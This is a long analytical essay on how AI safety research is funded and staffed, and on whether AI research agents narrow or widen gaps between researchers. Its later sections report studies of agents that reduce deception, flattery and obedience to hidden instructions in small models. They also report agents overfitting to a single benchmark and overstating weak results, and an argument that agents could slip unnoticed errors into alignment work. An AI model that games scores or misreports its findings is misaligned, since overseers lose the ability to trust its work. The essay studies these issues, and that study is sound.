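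Funders have tried several versions of a lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has drawn lots among suitable applications for its Explorer Grants since 2013. In a survey of 126 applicants, 63% accepted a lottery for these exploratory grants, but only 40% favoured one for other kinds of grant. The Volkswagen Foundation has tested a three-step version, in which reviewers reject the weak proposals, fund the few they all consider outstanding and draw lots among the rest. This version fits the NIH evidence best. However, Gigerenzer and colleagues report that applicants in pilot studies spent as long on their proposals with a lottery as without one, contrary to Gross and Bergstrom's model.

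*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes a German program that holds a lottery before peer review. In 2024, 5,792 eligible applicants sent in a short summary, 500 of them won the right to submit a full proposal, and reviewers chose 152 to fund. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the process cost €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million for ordinary review. Applicants were evenly split on which process they preferred.

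The program funds new ideas in higher education, and the study did not measure what the projects achieved. A lottery at that stage would also discard 91% of exceptional proposals before any expert had read them. That would be a serious loss if a few proposals are worth more than all the others. A lottery among only the proposals that have passed review avoids this problem.

A lottery also lets a funder find out what its grants achieve by following both winners and losers, who differ only by chance. The funder can compare reviewers' scores with later results among people who had the same funding. This advantage might matter most in a field with as little data as AI safety.

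### Long grants to people

Funders can also respond to unreliable judgements of projects by choosing people and letting them pick the projects. The directors of Germany's Max Planck Institutes, for example, receive a yearly sum to spend on research as they see fit. This makes some statistical sense, since a long grant pays for many projects and good and bad luck partly cancel out, as they do over the many papers of a physicist's career.

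The best-known evidence is *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. It compared 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) had appointed as investigators with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. At the time, HHMI appointed investigators for five-year terms, let them change direction and was lenient at the first review. NIH grants were usually shorter and paid for a specified project.

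After their appointment, the HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, or papers cited less than anything they had written before. Because they wrote more papers overall, the share that were flops hardly changed, while the share in the top 1% rose by about two fifths. They also moved into new subjects more often.

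HHMI investigators also get more money and a famous title, and the study can't separate the effects of these from the effects of freedom and time. HHMI may also have recognised promise that did not yet show in people's records. The policy only works for people with a record to judge, which few AI safety researchers have. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that judging people can also introduce bias. When a Canadian funder asked reviewers to focus on the applicant, 13.9% of men's applications succeeded, compared with 9.2% of women's. There was no significant difference when reviewers focused on the proposed research.

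### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, set out its approach in *Hits-based Giving* (2016). In it, co-founder Holden Karnofsky compared philanthropy to venture capital, in which a few enormous successes pay for many failures. His examples included Katharine McCormick, who paid for much of the research behind the contraceptive pill. He concluded that funders should be willing to make grants that will probably fail, that lack strong evidence and that many experts would reject.

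One objection is that this can excuse almost anything, because if failure is normal, a funder with nothing but failures can say that its hits are still to come. Suppose each of a good funder's grants has a 2% chance of becoming a hit, and each of a poor funder's has a 0.5% chance. After a hundred grants, the good funder has a 13% chance of having no hits and the poor one has a 61% chance. A long run of failures is therefore only moderate evidence of bad judgement, and the funder may need decades to collect enough evidence to tell. Karnofsky accepted that such grants could look like arrogance, and thought that a funder should know its subject thoroughly and be open about its uncertainty.

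Those are good habits, but they don't show whether the funder's judgement is any good. A funder can learn more by writing down beforehand what it expects within a year or two, such as a working prototype or a paper that changes another group's plans, and how likely it thinks that is. If grants that were given a 60% chance of an early result produce one only 20% of the time, the funder's forecasts are too optimistic, even if a few of the grants later have a very large impact.

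The argument for hits implies that averaging reviewers' scores can lead funders to choose the proposal with the lower expected value. Suppose four reviewers rate two proposals from 1 to 10, and each extra point doubles the value. The first proposal gets 7 from everyone. The second gets one 10 and three 4s, for an average of 5.5, so a funder that uses averages will choose the first. But a 4 is worth 16 units, a 7 is worth 128 and a 10 is worth 1,024. If each reviewer of the second proposal is equally likely to be right, its expected value is 268, more than twice that of the first.

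The second proposal can be the better choice even if the enthusiast is less reliable than the other reviewers. If it is worth either 1,024 or 16, the enthusiast only needs to have more than a one in nine chance of being right. The chance may be lower than that, because the highest of many scores is often a mistake (the optimizer's curse again). A funder can find out only by tracking how the proposals its reviewers disagreed about turn out.

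### How AI safety programs and funders choose

MATS has published an unusually detailed account of how it chose mentors for its winter 2024–25 program. Choosing a mentor is much like making a grant, since it commits several fellows' time and stipends to the mentor's ideas. The 87 people who applied to be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS had places for only 80.

MATS does not claim to be expert in every area, so it relies on what it calls a chain of trust, in which staff choose advisors, advisors choose mentors, and mentors choose fellows. Twelve advisors from companies, non-profits, think tanks and grantmakers rated mentor applicants from 1 to 10 and suggested how many fellows each should have. The median applicant had four ratings. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average of 7 or more, and picked some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied.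 It gave more fellows to mentors whom advisors rated highly, and for returning mentors it also considered ratings from earlier fellows and MATS research managers.

The advisors were much harder on some topics than others. MATS accepted 7 of 24 applicants in interpretability, the most popular subject, and 11 of 18 in oversight and control. This usefully corrects for crowding in interpretability if the advisors are right about which research matters, but if they are wrong, a dozen people's shared opinion has shaped a whole cohort. Some advisors were also applicants, although MATS ignored their ratings of themselves.

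An applicant with one 10 and three 4s would have averaged 5.5 and depended on the discretionary band. That band helps unusual topics more than unusual people, because an eccentric applicant working on a popular topic appears to add little variety. MATS also accepted one late applicant because they were very prominent in the field, an exception an unknown researcher with a brilliant idea could not have expected.

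When MATS published its account, one reader objected that statistics about the advisors' backgrounds gave outsiders no way to judge whether to trust the advisors. MATS replied that anonymity made the ratings more honest, but later named ten of the twelve advisors with their consent. The names help, but comparing the advisors' ratings with how each mentor's fellows later did would help more. MATS does not seem to have published such a comparison.

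The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported many AI safety organizations, has a system that addresses the averaging problem. Each recommender states how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant, and a computer program uses these judgements to simulate how the recommenders would divide the budget. The fund says it designed the system to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable. One enthusiastic recommender can therefore strongly influence who gets funded, whether their judgement is good or bad.

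*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022) covers more than 700 predictions that Open Philanthropy staff made about their grants. Things they had called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, but they were overconfident about things they considered nearly certain. Staff mostly scored their own predictions, which covered only grants that the organization had made. Accurate forecasts of whether a project will meet its next milestone also don't show that a funder can recognise the few projects that will have very large impact.

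A funder could test that by setting aside a tenth of its budget for proposals that one reviewer rates as exceptional but whose average score is too low for funding. Several years later, judges who don't know how each proposal was chosen could compare these projects with the ones funded for their high average scores. If a few of the single-reviewer picks turned out far better than anything in the other group, the funder should spend more of its budget on proposals chosen this way.

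## What an ordinary additional researcher is worth

One argument against funding fifty more AI safety researchers is that a few people produce most of the progress, so the median researcher adds little and growing the field matters less than finding those few. Neither side of this debate can measure impact, so both calculate with an assumed distribution, look at citations in older sciences or trust their own judgement of people.

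The first two steps hold if σ = 1.5, since the top 10% of researchers then produce 59% of the total impact and the median researcher achieves about a third of the average. The third step doesn't follow, because a funder can't tell in advance which recruits will be the median ones.

### Median, marginal and average

The marginal contributor is the person who joins when the field grows slightly or leaves when it shrinks. This person may be unlike both the average and the median researcher.

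Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 research jobs and employers hire those with the highest scores. If σ = 1.5 among the applicants and the scores have a ρ of 0.5, the hundred people hired compare as follows:

| Who | Impact (average applicant = 1) |
|---|---|
| Average of the 100 people hired | 3.0 |
| Last person hired, expected in advance | 2.0 |
| Median of the 100, once results are known | 1.2 |

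The last person hired had the lowest score of the hundred, but their expected achievement is about 2.0, over one and a half times what the median colleague achieves. The expected value is this high because it includes the small chance of an enormous success, which the median leaves out. Typically, the last person hired will achieve only about 0.85. The applicant ranked 101st was almost as promising as the one ranked 100th, so an employer with money for one more job should also expect about 2.0 from it.

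A commenter on the forum post *Does EA have a model for scientific impact* suggested estimating the value of joining a field as an ordinary performer by multiplying the gain from one more researcher by the ratio of the median to the mean. If a field's progress grows with the square root of its size, one more average researcher in a field of 1,400 adds 1/2,800 of the total so far. With σ = 1.5, the formula reduces this to about 1/8,600. That lower figure is right only for someone who is certain to end up in the middle. For a newcomer who could end up anywhere in the distribution, the right figure is the mean, 1/2,800, which is about three times as high.

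The same mistake leads people to underestimate what the field would lose by excluding researchers. With σ = 1.5, the half of researchers who turn out least productive produce only 7% of the total, but nobody can identify them in advance. The half whom evaluators rate lower in advance produce 23% if ρ is 0.5, and 33% if ρ is 0.3. In a field of 1,400 with ρ at 0.5, the lower-rated half would include about one of the 14 people who end up in the top 1%.

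Excluding the lower-rated half can still be right if the field has a fixed number of places and enough better candidates to fill them. With ρ = 0.5, someone from the higher-rated half is expected to achieve 3.4 times as much as someone from the lower-rated half. If the places would otherwise stay empty, the field loses the 23% of total expected impact that the lower-rated half would have contributed.

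### Do great discoveries rest on modest ones?

The median researcher could matter more than these figures suggest if the best researchers depend on everyone else's work. This idea is called the Ortega hypothesis, after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. The Spectator (1972) quotes him as crediting much of the progress of experimental science to "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". But he also thought geniuses create the framework in which such people can work, so he might not have accepted the hypothesis. The opposing view is the Newton hypothesis, after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants.

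Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested Ortega's idea on physicists in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). They found that even physicists who wrote fairly minor papers relied disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists. They concluded that a relatively small number of physicists produce the work that later discoveries are based on. The Spectator's writer thought they had demolished Ortega's idea.

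Part of that result may be arithmetic. If 1% of papers receive 20% of all citations, then 20% of all references must point to that 1%. A stronger test compares the references in important papers with those in ordinary ones. Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) did this for about 868,000 papers from 2003 in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* They reasoned that if the Ortega hypothesis is right, highly cited and ordinary papers should cite middling work equally often.

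They found instead that highly cited papers were more likely to cite other highly cited papers in all four broad fields they examined. The difference was large in the life and health sciences but much smaller in the social sciences and in the physical sciences, which included computer science.

Authors may cite whatever is already famous, but that can't easily explain the 2003 results. *Copied citations create renowned papers?* describes a model in which every paper is equally good and scientists copy some of their references. The model reproduces the real distribution of citations, in which 44 of about 24,000 papers had at least 500 each. In the 2003 results, though, the pattern hardly changed when Bornmann and colleagues counted only references to papers from 2002, which had had no time to become famous.

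Popular topics could still explain it. Papers on a popular topic cite one another, so they all collect many citations even if none is exceptional. In a young field, the most-cited papers may also just be the earliest. *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008) reports that in some fields, writing the first paper is a better way to get citations than writing the best one. A citation test of the Ortega hypothesis in AI safety would have to correct for the advantage of being early.

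Even a perfect citation test would show only whose work authors mention, not whether they would have succeeded without the rest. In the physical sciences, more than 80% of the references in the 2003 papers were to work outside the top 1%. Bornmann and colleagues accept that highly cited papers also draw on middling work, and that nobody knows whether those papers would have been possible without it. Physicists also rely on instruments that many people have gradually improved, and seldom cite those people. Bornmann and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their suggestion that it may be sensible to concentrate funding on elite scientists, especially in the life and health sciences.

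*Correlated Impact Dynamics in Science* (2023) gives another reason for caution. In its analysis, the references that eventually received at least 60 citations typically had no more than four when somebody built on them. About 15% of the papers that built most strongly on such overlooked work became hits, compared with 5% of all papers. A funder who had supported only recognised work might therefore have cut off some of the research that later breakthroughs needed. But the overlooked researchers were not necessarily ordinary. One of the paper's examples is John Goodenough, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on batteries.

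Citations can't show whether the top researchers were replaceable either. Ngo pointed out that if Newton had not made his discoveries, Leibniz would have. Finding out how much a field depends on its ordinary researchers would require observing what happens when it loses them, as economists have done for star researchers.

### The best work and the worst work

On some problems, only the best attempt counts. If a hundred groups look for a way to detect deception in AI systems and one finds it, the ninety-nine failures use up time and money but don't make the method worse. Additional researchers then help by adding chances of an exceptional result. With σ = 1.5, doubling a field from 1,400 to 2,800 people would raise its best single contribution by about a third, if the newcomers are as good as the people already there.

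On other problems, the result depends on the worst attempt, so many reliable people are more useful than one genius. Suppose 20 companies run dangerous AI systems, and each independently has a 1% chance of a disastrous failure. The chance of at least one disaster is 18%. A brilliant team that made one company perfectly safe would lower it only to 17%, while competent people who halved the risk at every company would lower it to less than 10%.

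AI safety probably includes both kinds of problem, and people's views on growth depend partly on which they think is harder. Ngo's *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* describes a debate on this with Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong. Pace thought that researchers would probably not find a technical solution, but that if they did, people would use it well. Ngo thought they probably would find one, but put the chance that companies and governments would then apply it carefully at perhaps 50%. Pace favoured a small, committed community, while Ngo favoured a broad one.

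Ngo's other reason for a broad community was that many capable people work better inside an existing system than outside it. Some would do well in a PhD on AI safety but could not teach themselves research from scratch, and others could run a policy group but not a start-up. He said he was one of the people who benefit from a standard path into the field.

### Who decides which ideas spread?

Ordinary researchers also choose which work to read, cite and build on. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has argued that the roughly median researchers in a field, rather than the most competent ones, mostly determine which ideas spread. If most of them understand statistics badly, bad statistics will spread even though the best researchers see the problem. He points to the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when other scientists repeated the studies. People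 had warned about poor statistical practices well before the crisis, but researchers kept using them. He concludes that a small community of unusually able people can outperform a whole field.

If Wentworth is right, the median researcher matters a great deal, but this makes growth look riskier. Suppose AI safety doubled in size and all the newcomers resembled people in its current lower half. The new median researcher would be only as good as today's 33rd percentile, and that person's taste would shape what the field reads.

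His critics doubted that the median researcher has so much power. One thought influence was closer to an 80/20 distribution, since a few people train most of the students and publish most of the papers in top journals. Others blamed incentives. Researchers who know that their field's methods are shaky may still use them to get grants, and lab heads may feel even more pressure to do so because other people's jobs depend on the funding. Another critic argued that the problem is smaller in fields where anyone can see what works, such as aircraft engineering, where even an average engineer can tell whether a colleague's design flies.

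That last reply seems the most useful for AI safety, because it suggests the answer depends on the topic. Median researchers can see whether a new attack breaks a model's safeguards, but they are less able to judge whether a theoretical argument about much more advanced systems is sound. A model by the cognitive scientist Paul Smaldino supports part of Wentworth's case. In it, poor methods can persist when reviewers favour their own practices, especially if they aren't fully competent to judge better ones. But contact with other disciplines helps better methods spread in the model, which is an argument against keeping a community small and closed.

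### Recruiting the few or growing the field

Ngo has since come to prefer outreach aimed only at the very best people, because he now thinks their success owes more to skill than he used to believe. He also believes that people who need a softened message or social proof before they get involved can rarely think clearly about AI risk, though he acknowledges that he needed a lot of social proof himself.

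A recruiter who ignored everyone in need of encouragement would have missed other very good people too. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance until a call with a careers adviser, among other things, persuaded him to explore AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, the testing organization he founded, would not exist without MATS. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% of whom named a specific field-building project among the main influences on their careers. The funder of many of those projects ran the survey and found some respondents through them, so 60% is probably too high for the field as a whole.

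Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, disagrees in *AI safety undervalues founders*. He argues that the field gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who start organizations and training programs, because a founder can recruit and train many people instead of adding only one person's work. Kidd reports that applications to MATS grow by 80% a year, while the number of researchers working in the field grows by only 25%. At that rate, the field would be six times its present size after eight years, and Kidd would like it to be 10 to 100 times as large. He acknowledges that he has a stake in the question and offers little evidence for many of his claims.

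Kidd responds to the claim that the field lacks good ideas by arguing that most smart people work outside it, so recruiting more of them should produce more ideas. He also says he doesn't really understand the worry that growth will dilute quality. He thinks programs and funders can keep their standards high, and he expects total impact to rise even if average quality falls.

The hiring example supports him on the last point. If employers hired 200 of the 1,000 applicants instead of 100, average impact would fall from 3.0 to 2.3, but total impact would rise by 56%, assuming the second hundred didn't hinder the first or do any harm.

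His main critic in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* thinks they do get in the way. The people a program tries to filter out want to get in, so they learn to look like the people it is trying to admit, which makes every test and reference less informative. On this view, growth lowers ρ. With σ = 1.5, if doubling the intake also reduced ρ from 0.5 to 0.3, the total would rise by only about 17%.

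Kidd answered that MATS had raised its standards with every program. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and coding scores and mentors' ratings had improved. The critic replied that he would expect the acceptance rate to fall if more people were trying to get past the filter. He thought the median participant had become worse, and that by the end of the program half could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd said this was wrong, and that participants now simply spent more time on experiments than on strategy.

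The acceptance rate can't show whether the quality of cohorts has changed, because it falls when more weak applicants apply, even if the same people get in. One person who took part in both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had declined slightly, with fewer outstanding people but also fewer very weak ones. Experienced researchers could provide better evidence by judging anonymous work from old and new cohorts, but they would first have to agree on whether experimental skill or understanding of AI risk matters more.

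### When projects can do great harm

A log-normal distribution has no values below zero, so all these calculations assume that no researcher has a negative impact. Pace made a similar assumption when he argued that people should put significant effort into learning to use high-variance strategies, which usually fail but occasionally succeed on a huge scale. He accepted that this is good advice only if impact has a long tail on the good side and not on the bad one, which he thought was true because most projects achieve nothing and a few solve crucial problems.

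One commenter disagreed, saying that small groups of passionate people have often changed the world for the worse, and gave the example of the Black Hand, the Serbian secret society linked to the assassination that set off the First World War. Ngo largely agreed, and suggested revolutions, campaigns against genetically engineered crops and perhaps OpenAI as other examples. But he couldn't think of many cases where a small group had created a technology that nobody else would have.

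Even a small chance of harm can cancel an ordinary researcher's expected value. If someone's work would otherwise add one unit of impact on average, a 1% chance of doing 100 units of damage reduces its expected value to zero. As the field grows, disasters become more likely, as do breakthroughs. If each researcher has a 0.1% chance of causing serious damage, the chance that at least one of them will is 75% in a field of 1,400 and 94% in a field of 2,800.

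Another participant suggested that Pace and Ngo might disagree because they differ on how much danger we are in. Suppose the world needs 15 units of progress to be safe, and expected progress is 10 units with a standard deviation of 3. The chance of reaching 15 is then 5%. Riskier projects that raise the standard deviation to 6 would increase that chance to 20%. But if the world needs only 5 units, the same projects would lower its chance of being safe from 95% to 80%. So pessimists have more reason than optimists to favor riskier projects. Someone replied that this is only part of the explanation, because increasing the chance of survival is good whatever that chance is to begin with.

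Recruiters face the same risk. Someone who helped run early recruitment workshops on AI risk recalled that his clearest effect on anyone was persuading a participant to care about AI. A few months later, the participant left an unrelated job to make OpenAI's systems more capable. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm, but he warned that influencing careers means making large bets on people one barely knows.

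Defenders of field-building reply that safety is so much smaller than AI development that even a program that sends many of its participants into AI development helps. If 10,000 people develop AI and 1,000 work on safety, a program that adds 500 people to each group lowers the ratio of developers to safety researchers from 10:1 to 7:1. These numbers are made up, and the ratio may be the wrong measure. If the 500 added developers bring dangerous systems forward by a year, the 500 added safety researchers have to compensate for the lost year.

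### When ordinary researchers are worth most

Ordinary researchers are most valuable when their work complements other people's. With σ = 1.5, the median researcher's own projects are worth about a third of the average researcher's. If the median researcher instead maintained software that made 20 average colleagues 3% more productive, the gain would be worth 60% of an average researcher's work. The research on lost colleagues suggests effects of this size are plausible, at least for people who give good advice.

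The choice of topic can matter more than the difference between a median and an average researcher. Suppose two topics are equally important, and progress on each grows with the square root of the number of people working on it. One more person then adds ten times as much to a topic with four researchers as to one with 400. Even a researcher a third as productive as the average would add about three times as much on the small topic as an average researcher would on the crowded one. But a newcomer may find nobody to learn from on the small topic.

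If mentors are scarce, a newcomer may take up time that another person would have received. The newcomer then adds only the difference between their contributions, which is close to zero if the two were about equally promising. This applies less to programs that turn willing mentors away, as MATS did for winter 2024–25. Whether more places would have been worth paying for depends on how good the rejected mentors were and whether anyone would have noticed if one of their projects was doing harm.

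## Whether AI research agents narrow or widen the gap between researchers

AI research agents are programs that use language models to search the literature, write code, run experiments and write up the results, working for hours or days with little help. They might narrow the gap between researchers by doing the work that weaker researchers do badly, or widen it by letting people who choose good questions investigate many more of them. The evidence covers output, benchmark scores and experts' ratings, not effects on AI risk.

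### Two mechanisms

Both effects are consistent with Shockley's model, in which a researcher's output is the product of eight abilities. A researcher who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight produces 26 times as much. If agents bring both researchers to the same level at four of the abilities (working on the problem effectively, writing, submitting the paper and persisting through revisions), the better researcher produces 5 times as much (1.5⁴).

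A tool that makes everybody ten times as productive leaves the ratio at 26. Agents widen the gap only if they multiply the better researcher's output by a larger factor, which they might do if good questions lead to many more useful experiments than bad ones. In the simplest version, agents multiply each person's output by the quality of the question chosen. Choosing a good problem is already one of Shockley's eight abilities, so it would count twice, and the ratio would rise to 1.5⁹, or 38.

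The table's last column shows the same changes applied to a whole field, again with a spread of 0.25 for each ability and a correlation of 0.3 between each pair of abilities.

| What agents do | Ratio between the two researchers | Top 1% of the field produce |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 14% |
| Multiply everyone's output by ten | 26 | 14% |
| Bring everyone to the same level at four abilities | 5 | 5% |
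| Multiply output by the quality of the question | 38 | 18% |
| Level the four abilities and multiply by the quality of the question | 8 | 7% |

On these numbers, agents narrow the gap much more than they widen it. To restore the 26-fold gap after levelling, the quality of the question would have to count five times. That is conceivable if agents let a researcher make five rounds of choices in the time one used to take, and each good choice builds on the last.

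Even if the gap narrows, employers would have to change what they look for, because coding skill would no longer distinguish candidates and research taste would account for more of the remaining difference. The employers MATS interviewed expect roughly this when they predict that automation will raise the bar for human contributors.

### Who gains from AI assistance

The best evidence for narrowing comes from ordinary jobs. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant suggested replies based partly on what the best workers did. Workers resolved 14% more issues per hour on average, but novices and low-skilled workers resolved 34% more, while the most skilled hardly changed. If a top worker had been twice as fast as a novice without the assistant, they would have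 been about 1.5 times as fast with it.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, access to the model raised below-average consultants' scores by 43% and above-average consultants' scores by 17%. On a task chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it, so assistance can also narrow the gap between people by leading them to wrong answers.

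Something similar may be happening with scientific writing. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the text of preprints to identify when scientists began writing with language models. After that, they produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom were presumably held back by writing in English. Shockley's model predicts this when a tool improves one weak factor. But the increase is only in the number of papers, and the study also found that polished writing was no longer a sign of good work.

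Studies of programmers conflict on whether AI helps beginners or experienced developers more. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomized trials with a total of 4,867 developers. Developers given a tool that suggests code as they type completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained more. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) looked for AI-written code in the public work of about 160,000 developers. Beginners used AI more, but only experienced developers became more productive. The trials are better evidence of cause and effect, since people who choose to use a tool differ from those who don't.

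Neither study is much evidence about agents that build whole features on their own. According to MATS's interviewees, senior engineers get far more out of these agents than juniors do. Seniors notice when the code is badly designed and tell the agent how to fix it, while juniors often accept it and end up with tangled code that somebody has to rewrite. These are only managers' impressions, but they are plausible, because supervising an agent takes judgement that juniors lack, whereas accepting a suggested line of code takes very little.

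*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that fits the same explanation. Half of the 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs in the trial were given an AI adviser. With the adviser, businesses that had been doing well improved by roughly 15%, and those that had been doing badly did roughly 8% worse. The adviser could suggest dozens of things to do, but the entrepreneurs still had to choose which to try.

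*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of scientists, covering 41 million papers. Scientists who use AI in their research publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, and receive nearly five times as many citations. If AI caused these differences, it has widened the gap between users and non-users. But productive scientists at rich institutions may have adopted AI first. Most of the AI in the study is older machine learning rather than agents. The gap will also close if everyone starts using AI.

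*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, should carry no weight as evidence that AI widens the gap between researchers, although people still repeat its conclusion. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings, and asked for its withdrawal. The paper had reported that an AI tool nearly doubled the output of the best materials scientists at a large company and did little for the bottom third. This seemed to be much stronger evidence of widening, and newspapers and economists cited it widely.

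### Research with a score to improve

The most relevant evidence from AI safety is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In the study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures in small language models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Most of the work took place at Anthropic, which makes the agents.

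Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, and tried again after seeing what the others had found. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, combined across three to five public benchmarks. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap and also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

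Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years in the field, submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours per idea and couldn't test or revise anything, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

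The human ideas for reducing deception varied widely in how well they worked. Anthropic reports that six researchers' ideas closed 20% of the gap on average. The agents' best method closed 82%, which was 20% better than the best human idea. The best human idea must therefore have closed about 68%, and the other five only about 10% on average. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

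The scoring makes inequality among experienced people look more extreme than it is. An idea's overall score is the geometric mean of its scores on three benchmarks, so a zero on any one of them makes the overall score zero. An idea that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scores 0%, while an idea that closes 10% on all three scores 10%. Almost everyone submitted only one idea, so luck could also explain much of the difference between people.

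Chen and colleagues then tested something close to the second mechanism. They started 30 new runs from the human ideas, one per run, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. On average, the two groups did about equally well. If agents multiply the value of the direction they are given, the runs that started from a good researcher's idea should have done better. In a further test on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), giving five agents five different human ideas made their early attempts more varied, but the variety had gone after about 20 attempts because the agents drifted to the same family of methods.

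So when a score is available and attempts are easy to make, the researcher's starting idea may hardly matter. But averaging over good and bad ideas could hide a real effect, so a better test would compare the final scores of runs that started from better and worse human ideas.

The choice of score does matter. When Chen and colleagues gave agents only one benchmark for hidden instructions, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other, making the model worse. A researcher who picks a poor measure can now go wrong faster and with much better-looking results. In this kind of research, taste now matters in choosing what to measure rather than in choosing the method.

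High scores also don't guarantee a useful method. An earlier experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), had agents look for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers, but their best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. The 2026 study was more successful. Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. Both figures cover only failures that people already knew how to measure.

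### Research without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no score to improve. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for computing power. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

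The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

Set against Shockley's list, the failures are strikingly lopsided. The agents could do the work and produce a manuscript. They were bad at recognising a worthwhile result, and presented negative findings from tiny data sets as substantive. They were bad at deciding when to stop, and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. They also didn't profit from criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both had dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. (Writing was not a clear success either, since the authors found the papers dense and hard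 to follow.)

The agents started with the original authors' questions and came up with first ideas close to the authors' own, so a good question was evidently not enough. The agents lacked judgement later, in dozens of decisions about what to try next and what to abandon. A capable researcher who checked in every few hours might have supplied that judgement. If so, agents would currently be most useful to people who already have it.

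Two papers are limited evidence for this. The authors knew that an AI had written what they were reviewing, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models and more papers. They also didn't compare strong and weak researchers using the same agents, which would show whether the gap widens.

Safety research may be especially hard to delegate to agents. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that it includes important tasks whose results people struggle to check, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. A researcher who can find such errors would become far more valuable, but if nobody can, the errors will mislead good and bad supervisors equally.

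### How much research taste varies

The case that AI research agents widen the gap depends on how much people differ in research taste. One of the few explicit estimates is in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts how quickly AI could automate AI research. Taste in this model also includes learning from experiments. The model multiplies a company's taste by the rate at which it can run experiments, so doubling either has the same effect.

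The model gives human taste a log-normal distribution in which someone at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. That is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so

σ = ln(3.7) ÷ 3.1 ≈ 0.42

and the top 1% hold about 3% of the total. This is less inequality than most people who talk about taste seem to have in mind. It is close to the σ of 0.46 for Q, the personal factor in physicists' citations, although the two estimates are unrelated.

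The evidence behind the figure is thin. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's parameters rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. The data on the shape of the taste curve seem to come from a survey with 12 respondents, which one of the model's builders advised readers to treat very skeptically.

How the model combines researchers' taste may matter more than the 3.7. It averages over a company's researchers, so in a company of 1,000, losing the person at the 99.9th percentile lowers the company's taste by about a quarter of a percent. One reader objected that the best researchers set directions for everybody else. The model's builders had meant to change this part but ran out of time. If the person at the 99.9th percentile chose every experiment, the company's taste would be 3.4 times the average. A modest difference between individuals can therefore become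 a large difference between organizations, depending on who decides what the agents work on.

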